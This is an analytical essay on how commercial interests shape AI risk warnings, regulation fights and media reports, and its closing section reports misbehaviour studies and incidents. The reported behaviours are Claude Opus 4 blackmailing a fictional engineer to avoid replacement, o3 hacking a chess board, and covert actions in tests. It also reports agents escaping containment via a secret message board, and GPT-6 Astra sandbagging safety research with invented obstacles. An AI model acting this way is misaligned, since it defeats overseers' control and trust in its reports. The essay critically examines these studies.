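| November 2026 | AI far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" | Democrats were about to take over Congress; lawmakers had drafted several AI bills |

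The 2015 remark is the best guide to what Altman believed, because he had no AI company to promote then, although he was soon recruiting for one. He became calmer once OpenAI had a successful product and governments were threatening to regulate it. That timing fits the reasons for reassurance better than the theory that fear sells, since he was raising more money than ever while talking about extinction less.

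A kinder explanation is that he changed his mind as he learned more. ChatGPT mostly did as people asked, which could have made him less worried, and the events of 2026 could have worried him again. The dates fit this about as well as they fit opportunism. His return to alarm put him at odds with Trump, who flatly rejected a slowdown, but it suited a company that had just suffered an embarrassing incident and needed to look responsible.

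Altman's words alone aren't enough to establish motive. The contrast is sharper with his colleague Greg Brockman, who in 2025 helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI laws. In November 2026, he and Altman jointly called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people.

### Laws supported and fought

If companies warn in order to get regulation, they should welcome it when it arrives. The first big test of this was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest models test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, got some of the changes it wanted, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

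OpenAI's opposition to the bill does not fit Sacks's account well. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and OpenAI tried to stop it even though its chief executive had asked the Senate for regulation the year before. A company that wanted to burden its rivals with paperwork would have had little reason to oppose the bill. The episode fits AlgorithmWatch's account better, since OpenAI had willingly discussed a distant danger but resisted a binding law about it.

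In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a plan to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, while OpenAI proposed that federal requirements be voluntary. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (2025), Brennan, Kak and Myers West still distrusted Amodei's alternative because they feared the industry would write a weak federal standard that would replace stronger state laws. Anthropic then supported SB 53, California's narrower successor to SB 1047, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

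Brennan and colleagues' fear looked well founded in October 2026, when Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill. The bill would let the government block a model only if a judge approved and the model posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, such as more than 50 deaths. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* notes that the bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

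Anthropic's leaked draft bill angered safety advocates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of the government failing to enforce them against everyone. He also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who was more forgiving. Bullock thought the bill was weaker than a rival proposal in the House, but saw a possible reason in the risk that a president who disliked an AI company could abuse the power to shut down its models. Anthropic had good grounds to worry about that, because the government had blacklisted it in February and switched it off in June.

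Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out much of what the company wanted and that it would revise the section on state laws. Six weeks later, in his November essay, Amodei proposed a considerably tougher law. He wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Criticism from people whose support Anthropic wants probably had some effect, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to write the rules for its own benefit.

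### Who would pay for slower progress

The calls to slow down began in June, when Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for pausing frontier development, on the condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. The software developer Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, thought it "pretty convenient" to ask rivals to stop while billions of dollars were coming in. He had a point, because during a pause that binds everyone, the leading companies keep their customers and can spend less on training new models, whereas a company that pauses alone loses ground.

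Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers had all endorsed slower progress within nine hours of Amodei's September essay. Amodei wanted outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits agreed with government help, and eventually a deal that included China. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that nobody had named a model that would be delayed as a result.

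Sacks told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that they were the frontier, so they could do it without permission, a new regulator or an exemption from competition law. His challenge was fair and unusually easy to check. If they didn't slow down, he added, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

Anthropic met part of it on 30 November, when Amodei announced the six-week delay to training its next model. He denied that a safety incident had caused the delay. The company had also barred each new frontier model, for 14 days, from helping to develop its successors, except on safety work, and was moving more than 100 staff to safety and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the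 delay used up nearly half of it. Meanwhile, Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes.

Sacks still called the plan regulatory capture, because Amodei also wanted Congress to make such measures compulsory. He objected that small companies can't absorb fixed costs the way big ones can. But an ordinary start-up would pay nothing. Amodei's rules would cover only frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that, under the framework Anthropic published in June, a developer of very large models would be covered only if it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research.

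Companies just above the threshold would bear the heaviest burden relative to their revenue. If audits, reports and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and about 0.06% for Anthropic. Sacks is right about fixed costs, but the burden would fall on a handful of well-funded challengers.

The proposed speed limit, by contrast, would constrain the leading company most. Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one. If a company produces such a model every six months, it would lose its best research tool for a third to a half of that time. A company that is still catching up has no such model to set aside. A leader trying to lock in its position would be unlikely to choose this rule unless it expected to be overtaken anyway.

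Other parts of the plan deserve more suspicion. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a power to block models above a certain ability could end the free release of powerful open models. Those may be the most serious long-term competition that Anthropic and OpenAI face. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also objects to the evaluators. METR, the best known, gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR takes no money from AI companies, but a rival could reasonably ask for a different inspector. Amodei's November plan would allow government agencies to do the testing, which would answer this objection if they had the staff.

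### Sincere people and useful beliefs

Albergotti, who has covered corporate claims of this kind for years, thinks Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". Warnings and money can go together even when the warnings are sincere.

Suppose 100 people think about starting an AI company. Twenty believe AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, and the other 80 expect useful software. Training the largest models costs billions, so people who expect enormous results are much more likely to try. If half of the worried group and one in twenty of the others start companies, there will be ten worried founders and four unworried ones. Most of the leading companies will then issue warnings, and most of the investment will go to companies that warn, even if every founder is honest and no investor cares about the danger.

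OpenAI and Anthropic fit this account, since people worried about AI risk founded both. Companies also tend to keep using the messages that help them. Staff repeat an essay that brought in recruits and customers, and quietly drop one that frightened a client. After a few years, the company's public statements can look like a planned campaign even though nobody planned one.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, finds something similar in essays that Altman and Amodei published within weeks of each other in 2024. Both men say they are not prophets but still prophesy, present advanced AI as the next step in history, fit the risks into a hopeful story, and imply that companies like theirs are essential to a good outcome. Barkett thinks two rival companies with such different cultures converged because they occupy the same position. But two essays are a small sample, and Amodei could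 have been influenced by Altman's, which came out first.

Self-interest may affect what people conclude from the danger more than whether they believe in it. Someone can sincerely think AI might kill everyone and still too readily accept that his own company should build it. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pressing on.

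Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he could find no explanation of how the company would know it had reached that point.

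## The market for stories of AI catastrophe

Film-makers were earning money from stories of AI catastrophe decades before companies sold chatbots. *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network tries to wipe out humanity, cost about $6.4 million to make and took about $78 million at the box office. Many others now sell such stories, and what they receive in return affects how accurate they need to be.

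| Seller | Product | Paid in | Who has to believe the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| News outlet | Articles | Subscriptions, advertising | Readers, a little |
| Author | Books | Sales, speaking fees | Some readers |
| Film-maker | Entertainment | Tickets, streaming deals | Nobody |
| Forecasting group | Scenarios, usually free | Donations | Donors |
| Investment researcher | Trading ideas | Subscriptions, trading profits | Other investors |
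| Security or compliance vendor | Protection, audits | Contracts | Whoever holds the budget |
| Campaign group | Pressure for new laws | Donations, volunteers' time | Supporters and lawmakers |

An investor can profit from a story she thinks is false if other investors sell because of it. A security vendor's customers may eventually learn whether its product works, but buyers can't return a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

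Stories about the distant future are especially safe to sell. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises that attract attention and investment for longer than ordinary hype does because they are too vague and distant to check now. The paper is theoretical and concerns AI's promised benefits, but warnings of catastrophe that give no date have the same advantage.

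### What readers click on

The website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story to see which drew the most clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

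These are percentages of a low click rate. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would add about 320 clicks per million people. Other differences between headlines can matter far more. Four headlines for the same cannabis story had click rates ranging from 0.58% to 0.94%.

The researchers had also expected words associated with fear to attract readers, but these words slightly reduced clicks. Sad words increased clicks, and angry words made no clear difference. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear may influence what people share in public more than what they read in private. The experiments are good evidence that gloomy wording attracts readers, but they compared different wordings of the same story, so they can't show whether people would rather read about extinction than about a cure for cancer.

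What readers already believe may matter more. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories to suit them. In the model, readers also dislike slant for its own sake, so the report that pleases them most is a compromise:

report = evidence + (belief − evidence) × *c* ÷ (*c* + *s*)

Here *c* is how much readers dislike being contradicted and *s* is how much they dislike slant. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of some AI disaster, alarmed readers believe the chance is 18%, sceptical readers believe it is 2%, and both groups dislike contradiction and slant equally. The alarmed readers' ideal newspaper reports 14%, and the sceptical readers' ideal newspaper reports 6%.

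A second newspaper for alarmed readers would do better to charge less and print 14% than to print 10%. Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006) quotes the economists' conclusion that competition lowers prices but "does not reduce, and may even exaggerate, media bias". When readers disagree with one another, rival newspapers move towards the extremes. Someone who read both newspapers in the example could average their figures to get back to 10%, but few people pay for a newspaper that annoys them.

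If the model is right, stories of AI catastrophe should draw the most readers when they describe dangers people already worry about. Hoes and Gilardi found that people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. The model therefore implies that stories about lost jobs would attract more readers than stories about extinction.

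### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI systems that improve themselves faster and faster. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it with three colleagues. According to the *AI Futures Project* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the story has two endings: one in which international competition leads to a catastrophic loss of human control, and another in which governments coordinate to slow development and avert the immediate disaster.

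The scenario is free to read. Manifund's *AI Futures Project*, a fundraising page, reports about a million unique visitors. It also lists income of $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to reduce extreme risks, and $3.05 million from private donors. Because donors pay for the work, the authors have to keep them interested but don't have to please a mass audience.

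None of the authors' pay depended on AI shares rising. Kokotajlo may still own OpenAI shares, since the company dropped its threat to take them away. That would give him a reason to want OpenAI to succeed, but his scenario is an argument for slowing it down.

The scenario's title may be its most commercial feature, because a specific, early date makes a forecast easier to remember. On its fundraising page, the group proposed a new ending with a longer timeline, to make clear that "we aren't confident in AGI by 2027 or soon after". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at almost any intellectual task.) The group gave itself only a 25% to 50% chance of writing it.

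### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can reliably choose a system's goals. If a system became much more intelligent than people and had the wrong goals, they think it would kill everyone, perhaps simply by using the planet's resources for something else. They call for a worldwide halt. Unlike *AI 2027*, the book doesn't say when the disaster would happen, so it can't be discredited by a missed date.

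The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Authors typically receive 10% to 15% of a hardback's price, so 100,000 copies at $30 would earn its two authors a combined $300,000 to $450,000. That is a lot for a book, but a senior AI researcher could earn more in a year at a frontier developer.

Both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that depends on donations, so they gain from publicity beyond book sales. In December 2025, less than three months after the book was published, the institute began its first fundraiser in six years. But Yudkowsky was making similar arguments long before they could sell many books. His conclusion also does little to help sell AI shares, because a developer that accepted it would have to close.

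### The memo from June 2028

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written as a financial memo from the future. Citrini sells investment research and promises subscribers on its website that they will "never have to ask 'what's the trade?'" (Citrini Research, 2026).

In the memo, AI agents replace so many office workers that unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38%. Companies spend the wage savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs, and former high earners stop paying their mortgages. The memo's term for the result is "Ghost GDP", output that enriches the owners of computing power but never reaches ordinary consumers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). In this scenario, the economy collapses because the AI products work, not because people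 lose control of them.

Citrini founder James van Geelen and his co-author, Alap Shah, called their report "a scenario, not a prediction" in its preface, which OODA Loop reproduces. *הדו"ח הוויראלי גרם טלטלה* (2026), from the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, says the Citrini report received more than 22 million views on X. That is far more than the million visitors to *AI 2027*, which would be consistent with people worrying more about jobs than extinction, although a view on X may last only a second.

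The next day, the S&P 500 lost about 1% and a fund that tracks software companies lost 4.8%, according to Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?*. IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first AI sell-off "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

It is fair to attribute the market fall only partly to the essay. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) notes that Anthropic had announced that its tools could handle Cobol, an old programming language central to part of IBM's business. Investors were also still reacting to Anthropic's new code scanner, and Van Geelen himself mentioned tariffs and geopolitics. The software fund had been falling since September. It had already lost about 32% before the essay appeared, and a 4.8% drop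 then brought the total loss to roughly 35%.

The best evidence that the essay affected share prices comes from companies that had little to do with software. The essay had named DoorDash, which delivers food, and American Express as likely victims, because an AI agent that shops for its owner would look for cheaper ways to order and pay. Shares in both companies fell. A code scanner or a Cobol tool wouldn't explain those falls, but tariffs might, since they affect consumer spending. A better test would compare the companies in the essay with close competitors that it left out.

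Fahrutdinov's *"Alchemist" who earned 200%* reports, citing Bloomberg, that Citrini had not bet against ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express. Its model portfolio included Nvidia, Alphabet and other companies that benefit from AI, and van Geelen admitted that it was not built for a financial crisis. This counts against the suspicion that he wrote the essay to make money from a crash. But Citrini had an interest in the story, because Shah expected chipmakers to benefit from AI and Citrini owned shares in chipmakers. Shah also manages money at a separate firm, Lotus Technology Management, whose positions the article does not cover.

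The more obvious reward was publicity. Citrini had more than 119,000 subscribers, though many may read only its free posts. If one view in 10,000 led to a $500 subscription, 22 million views would bring in $1.1 million. Van Geelen told Bloomberg that he would not have given the essay away if he had known how the market would react. He first became widely known for betting against Silicon Valley Bank a few months before it collapsed, so he already knew that one correct warning could help a career. Citrini Research later joked that its scenarios had also brought death threats, but "only *semi*-credible ones".

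Other investors made money from falling software shares. Kikar HaShabbat cites an estimate by the data firm S3 Partners that hedge funds had gained about $24 billion from bets against software companies since the start of the year. These funds had a good reason to share the essay, whether or not they agreed with its economics.

### The market for reassurance

Within days, other writers were countering the story. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, a post on his newsletter, the economist Paul Krugman compared the sell-off to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers exaggerated that panic, partly for the commercial purpose of discrediting radio, which was taking their advertising.

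The columnist Josh Barro wrote in *Good Things Are Good* that the memo made little sense. Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* copied the memo's format and reached the opposite conclusion. The most detailed reply came from Citadel Securities, a trading firm that makes money whether prices rise or fall. Its analyst Frank Flight noted that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. He also argued that replacing office workers on the scale the memo described would require so much computing power that the price of computing would rise, and that companies would stop replacing workers once a machine cost more than a person.

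Flight's argument about costs is sound as long as the price of computing rises faster than AI becomes more efficient. His reassurance about wages is weaker. Lichtenberg describes a counterexample, the "Engels' pause" of the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. Many workers could be worse off even if Citrini's crash is implausible. Shah's forecast that AI could reduce white-collar employment by 5% within 18 months (by about August 2027) is more modest and will be easier to judge.

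One kind of reassurance about AI is the promise that it will be wonderful. The investor Marc Andreessen made that promise in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested billions of dollars in technology companies and helped fund Leading the Future's campaign of more than $100 million against strict AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation. On those figures, reassurance has more than five times as much funding as warnings.

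Other sellers argue that AI is overrated, as in Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* (2025). Investors can bet on this view. Axios' *"Big Short" investor's challenge signals shift in Wall Street's AI romance* (2025) reports that Michael Burry's firm had disclosed options that would pay out if shares fell, covering roughly $912 million of Palantir stock and $187 million of Nvidia stock. Such options usually cost far less than the shares they cover. Burry also shared the Citrini memo, joking that people thought he was the pessimist. An investor betting on a fall can use a story in which AI fails or one in which it succeeds too well.

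Few writers promote the middle position. *AI Panic Ignores Important Evidence* (2026), a column published in Advisor Perspectives four days before the Citrini essay, argued that AI was useful and that its effects would be uneven, gradual and impossible to predict. It called this "the boring truth, however unlikely it is to go viral". But a prediction of gradual change is as much a forecast as one of sudden change, and being boring doesn't make it true.

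### Who pays the worriers

A few rich donors fund much of the research and campaigning on extreme AI risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has distributed $141 million since 2019, mostly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*. In 2025, it distributed $34.3 million, 86% of it to AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In October 2026, it gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

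Critics say this money has made a fringe worry look like a consensus. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public should assess risk, discusses a *Washington Post* article about the spread of such fears at elite universities. The article described extinction by AI as "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows working on AI policy in congressional offices. A group that depends on grants to prevent a catastrophe also has a reason not to conclude that it is unlikely.

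The donors have financial interests as well. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. If the warnings they fund raise Anthropic's value, both men could profit.

The groups have good answers to some of these criticisms. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve investigation, which is the "low bar" in the paper's title. Tallinn has also funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose proposed halt would destroy much of the value of his Anthropic shares. Disclosing donations also lets readers judge for themselves, and Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The AI Futures Project is less open, since it attributes much of its funding to "a major individual donor".

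The critics' complaint about consensus is harder to answer, because a foundation that believes in a danger will naturally fund people who agree. If ten groups with the same funder reach the same conclusion, a legislator should not count that as ten independent opinions, whether the funder is a foundation worried about AI or an AI investor paying them to oppose regulation.

### Do these stories distract from present harms?

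In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Luccioni and LaCroix go further. They write that the people raising the alarm about AI are selling the thing they warn about, whereas in an ordinary moral panic authorities exaggerate the threat from some outside group. They think the resulting panic helps distract the public from real harms and paralyses efforts to deal with them.

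Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments to test the part of this claim that concerns the public. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, another 3,000 people from the United States and the United Kingdom in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in writing of similar quality. If stories of extinction distract people, those who read them should rate present harms, such as bias and misinformation, as less serious than people who read nothing do.

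| Rating of AI's present harms | Change in first or second experiment | Change in third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the 0.42-point fall in perceived impact looks like a sign that people were distracted from present harms, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more people. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few striking results would probably have appeared by chance. After they corrected for this, only the first change in the table was clear. Reading about extinction made people slightly more likely to think AI capable of causing present harms, which is the opposite of distraction.

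This is good evidence against the idea that worry about one danger reduces worry about another. But the participants answered right after reading five headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage. Emma Hoes was careful to say in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

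The study also did not measure the attention of journalists or lawmakers, which is more limited than public concern. A reader can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a committee that spends four of its ten yearly hearings on extinction has six left for everything else. The record from 2023 is mixed. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November focused on the most advanced models, while President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the summit opened, covered both dangerous models and discrimination.

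To test the critics' claim that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, researchers could count hearings, investigations and front-page articles about those harms before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. A rise in the total would not disprove the claim, because ChatGPT had increased interest in every AI subject. The claim would have strong support if present harms got fewer hearings than before as well as a smaller share of the attention. A smaller share of a much larger total would be weak support.

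## How commercial framing distorts reports of model behaviour

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that described the model blackmailing a fictional engineer. Anthropic had asked the model to act as an assistant at an invented company and had given it emails implying that the company would soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic had also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

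### From the test to the headline

Anthropic stated the main conditions in the card. It had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Anthropic also noted that Claude preferred to plead with managers by email when it could. The model blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and as sharing its values.

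The card did not give the number of runs. If Anthropic ran the test 100 times, the true rate was probably between about 75% and 90%. If it saw eight threats in ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Even a thousand runs would measure the rate only in this scenario, and would not help anyone predict how often the model would blackmail people in a real office, where it would have other options.

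The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", omitted the test's invented company, the affair and the model's restricted choice. The programmer Simon Willison called the blackmail one of the system card's most entertaining details and was not surprised that it got so much media attention.

The card compared Opus 4 only with earlier Claude models, so readers could have thought blackmail was peculiar to Claude. A month later Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that tested 16 models from several companies, with 100 runs each. The blackmail target was again fictional, this time an executive.

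| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (adapted scenario) | Meta | 12% |
| o3 (adapted scenario) | OpenAI | 9% |
| o4-mini (adapted scenario) | OpenAI | 1% |

VentureBeat reported an "up to 96% blackmail rate against executives" in its headline. The 96% figure is the highest of 16 results, and the highest result tends to rise as researchers test more models, even if the typical model is no worse. The headline also left out the word "fictional", and the article described the systems as having "deliberately" chosen harm.

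A less publicised result came from one version of the test, in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. This could mean that tests understate the danger, though the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also wrote that it knew of no such case in real use.

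The follow-up made the original finding much more informative. It also helped Anthropic, because the story was now about products across the industry rather than only its own.

### Lessons from apes

Researchers say an AI system is "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which later tested Mythos.

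In the ape language research, a chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's best-known long "sentence" used 16 signs to beg for an orange. Funding for the research disappeared after Terrace published his results.

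Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has similar faults. It relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that implies models have beliefs and desires. They object to the blackmail test because Anthropic put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways for it to reach its goal.

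They also suspect that much of the alarm about model behaviour comes from the frightening stories around it. Nobody would worry about a model that wavered after researchers told it to recommend one dessert and then said another was better. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down may be doing the same thing, but people cite that as evidence of existential risk. The comparison is useful for finding the cause of the behaviour, but it is less reassuring about the consequences, because a model that ignores a shutdown order out of confusion still keeps running.

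Broad definitions can also inflate results. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept was hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which might have been bad moves rather than hacks.

The critics also contradict themselves when describing a study. They first say that models that used a hint mentioned it in only 20% to 30% of cases. A few pages later, they say the models failed to mention it in 20% to 30% of cases, which would mean the models mentioned it about three times as often. Nobody had a commercial motive for this error, so some distortion comes from ordinary carelessness.

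Summerfield and colleagues anticipated several objections. Some researchers argue that one example is enough to prove that a dangerous behaviour is possible. The team answers that nobody can tell a tendency from an accident without repeating the test. Others argue that models change too quickly to wait for every control. The team partly accepts this, but considers the field too willing to trade rigour for speed. A third objection is that a model able to scheme is dangerous whether or not it tends to. The team replies that people can at least tell an obedient model what to do. This offers little protection if the person giving the instructions is a criminal.

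Some later work came closer to what the critics wanted. In September 2025, OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research published tests for "covert actions", which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took such actions in the tests. The researchers then trained o3 against the behaviour, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% when they repeated the tests. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the fall.

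### What real incidents change

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skill. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of the agents had worked together on the test through a secret message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI did not know at the time that they were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). Similar incidents occurred at Anthropic, which later described some of them in its prospectus.

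The complaint about contrived scenarios applies much less to the Hugging Face incident, because nobody designed a scenario to prompt the agents to break in. The incident resembles cheating in an exam more than blackmailing someone to avoid replacement, so it is strong evidence that agents will sometimes break rules to finish a task but weak evidence that they will act to preserve themselves. Outsiders also can't calculate how often such break-ins happen without knowing how many similar runs ended without one.

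Contrived scenarios can make a model look worse than it is in normal use, but laboratory tests can also miss problems. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that staff using a long-running model had seen failures that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access.

News reports of real incidents also lose details. Axios wrote that laboratories "can no longer guarantee" that agents won't swarm and escape, which implies they once could. Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. The investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July.

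### When silence is bad news

When a developer keeps a finding to itself, readers can't check it against its source as they could a published one. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news if they know the seller has information it could prove.

Suppose every developer runs the same test and learns how often its model deceives users, and the rates are spread evenly between 0% and 10%. If buyers assume that a developer that doesn't publish its rate has the average rate of 5%, every developer below 5% gains by publishing. The remaining developers then average 7.5%, so those between 5% and 7.5% publish too. This continues until every developer except the worst has a reason to publish.

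The argument fails when outsiders don't know who ran the test, as the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose only 50 of 100 developers ran it, and nobody outside knows which. The other 50 have no result to publish, so a developer with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. The process stops at 5.9%, with about 29 developers publishing lower rates and 21 withholding higher ones. Buyers then assume a rate of 5.9% for every silent developer, including one whose model deceives users 10% of the time.

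AI developers can choose from thousands of tests, and their system cards cover only some of them. If a card doesn't mention blackmail, the developer may have found none, found a lot or never tested for it.

### The disclosure penalty

The theory also assumes that publishing does a developer no harm. One that publishes a bad finding can lose customers, attract regulators and give its rivals something to quote, while a rival that says nothing avoids all this. This harm, the disclosure penalty, can fall on the more careful company.

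Suppose one laboratory reports 20 bad episodes in 10,000 trials and another reports one in 500 trials. The rate is 0.2% for both, but the first laboratory has given journalists 20 times as many episodes to put in headlines. The most lurid of those 20 will also usually be worse than the second laboratory's single episode.

The first laboratory's estimate is far more reliable. Its true rate is probably between 0.12% and 0.31%, while the second's could be anywhere from almost zero to 1.1%. If the true rate is 0.2%, a laboratory that runs 500 trials has a 37% chance of seeing no bad episodes, and it could then truthfully announce a clean record. The penalty therefore gives companies a reason to test less, which is worse than hiding results because the company itself never learns about the problem.

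### Has the penalty changed what developers publish?

AI companies have sometimes published safety reports after releasing a model, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

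This is poor evidence of a disclosure penalty. Google and OpenAI acted before the blackmail headlines appeared, and a company in a hurry might publish late even if it had nothing to hide. A developer that dropped a test from its next card after bad publicity would be better evidence. Anthropic instead extended its blackmail test to 15 more models.

OpenAI's disclosure of 4 November 2026 also suggests that the penalty does not silence the leading companies. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time, sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling the user. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, researchers had noticed in August that Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

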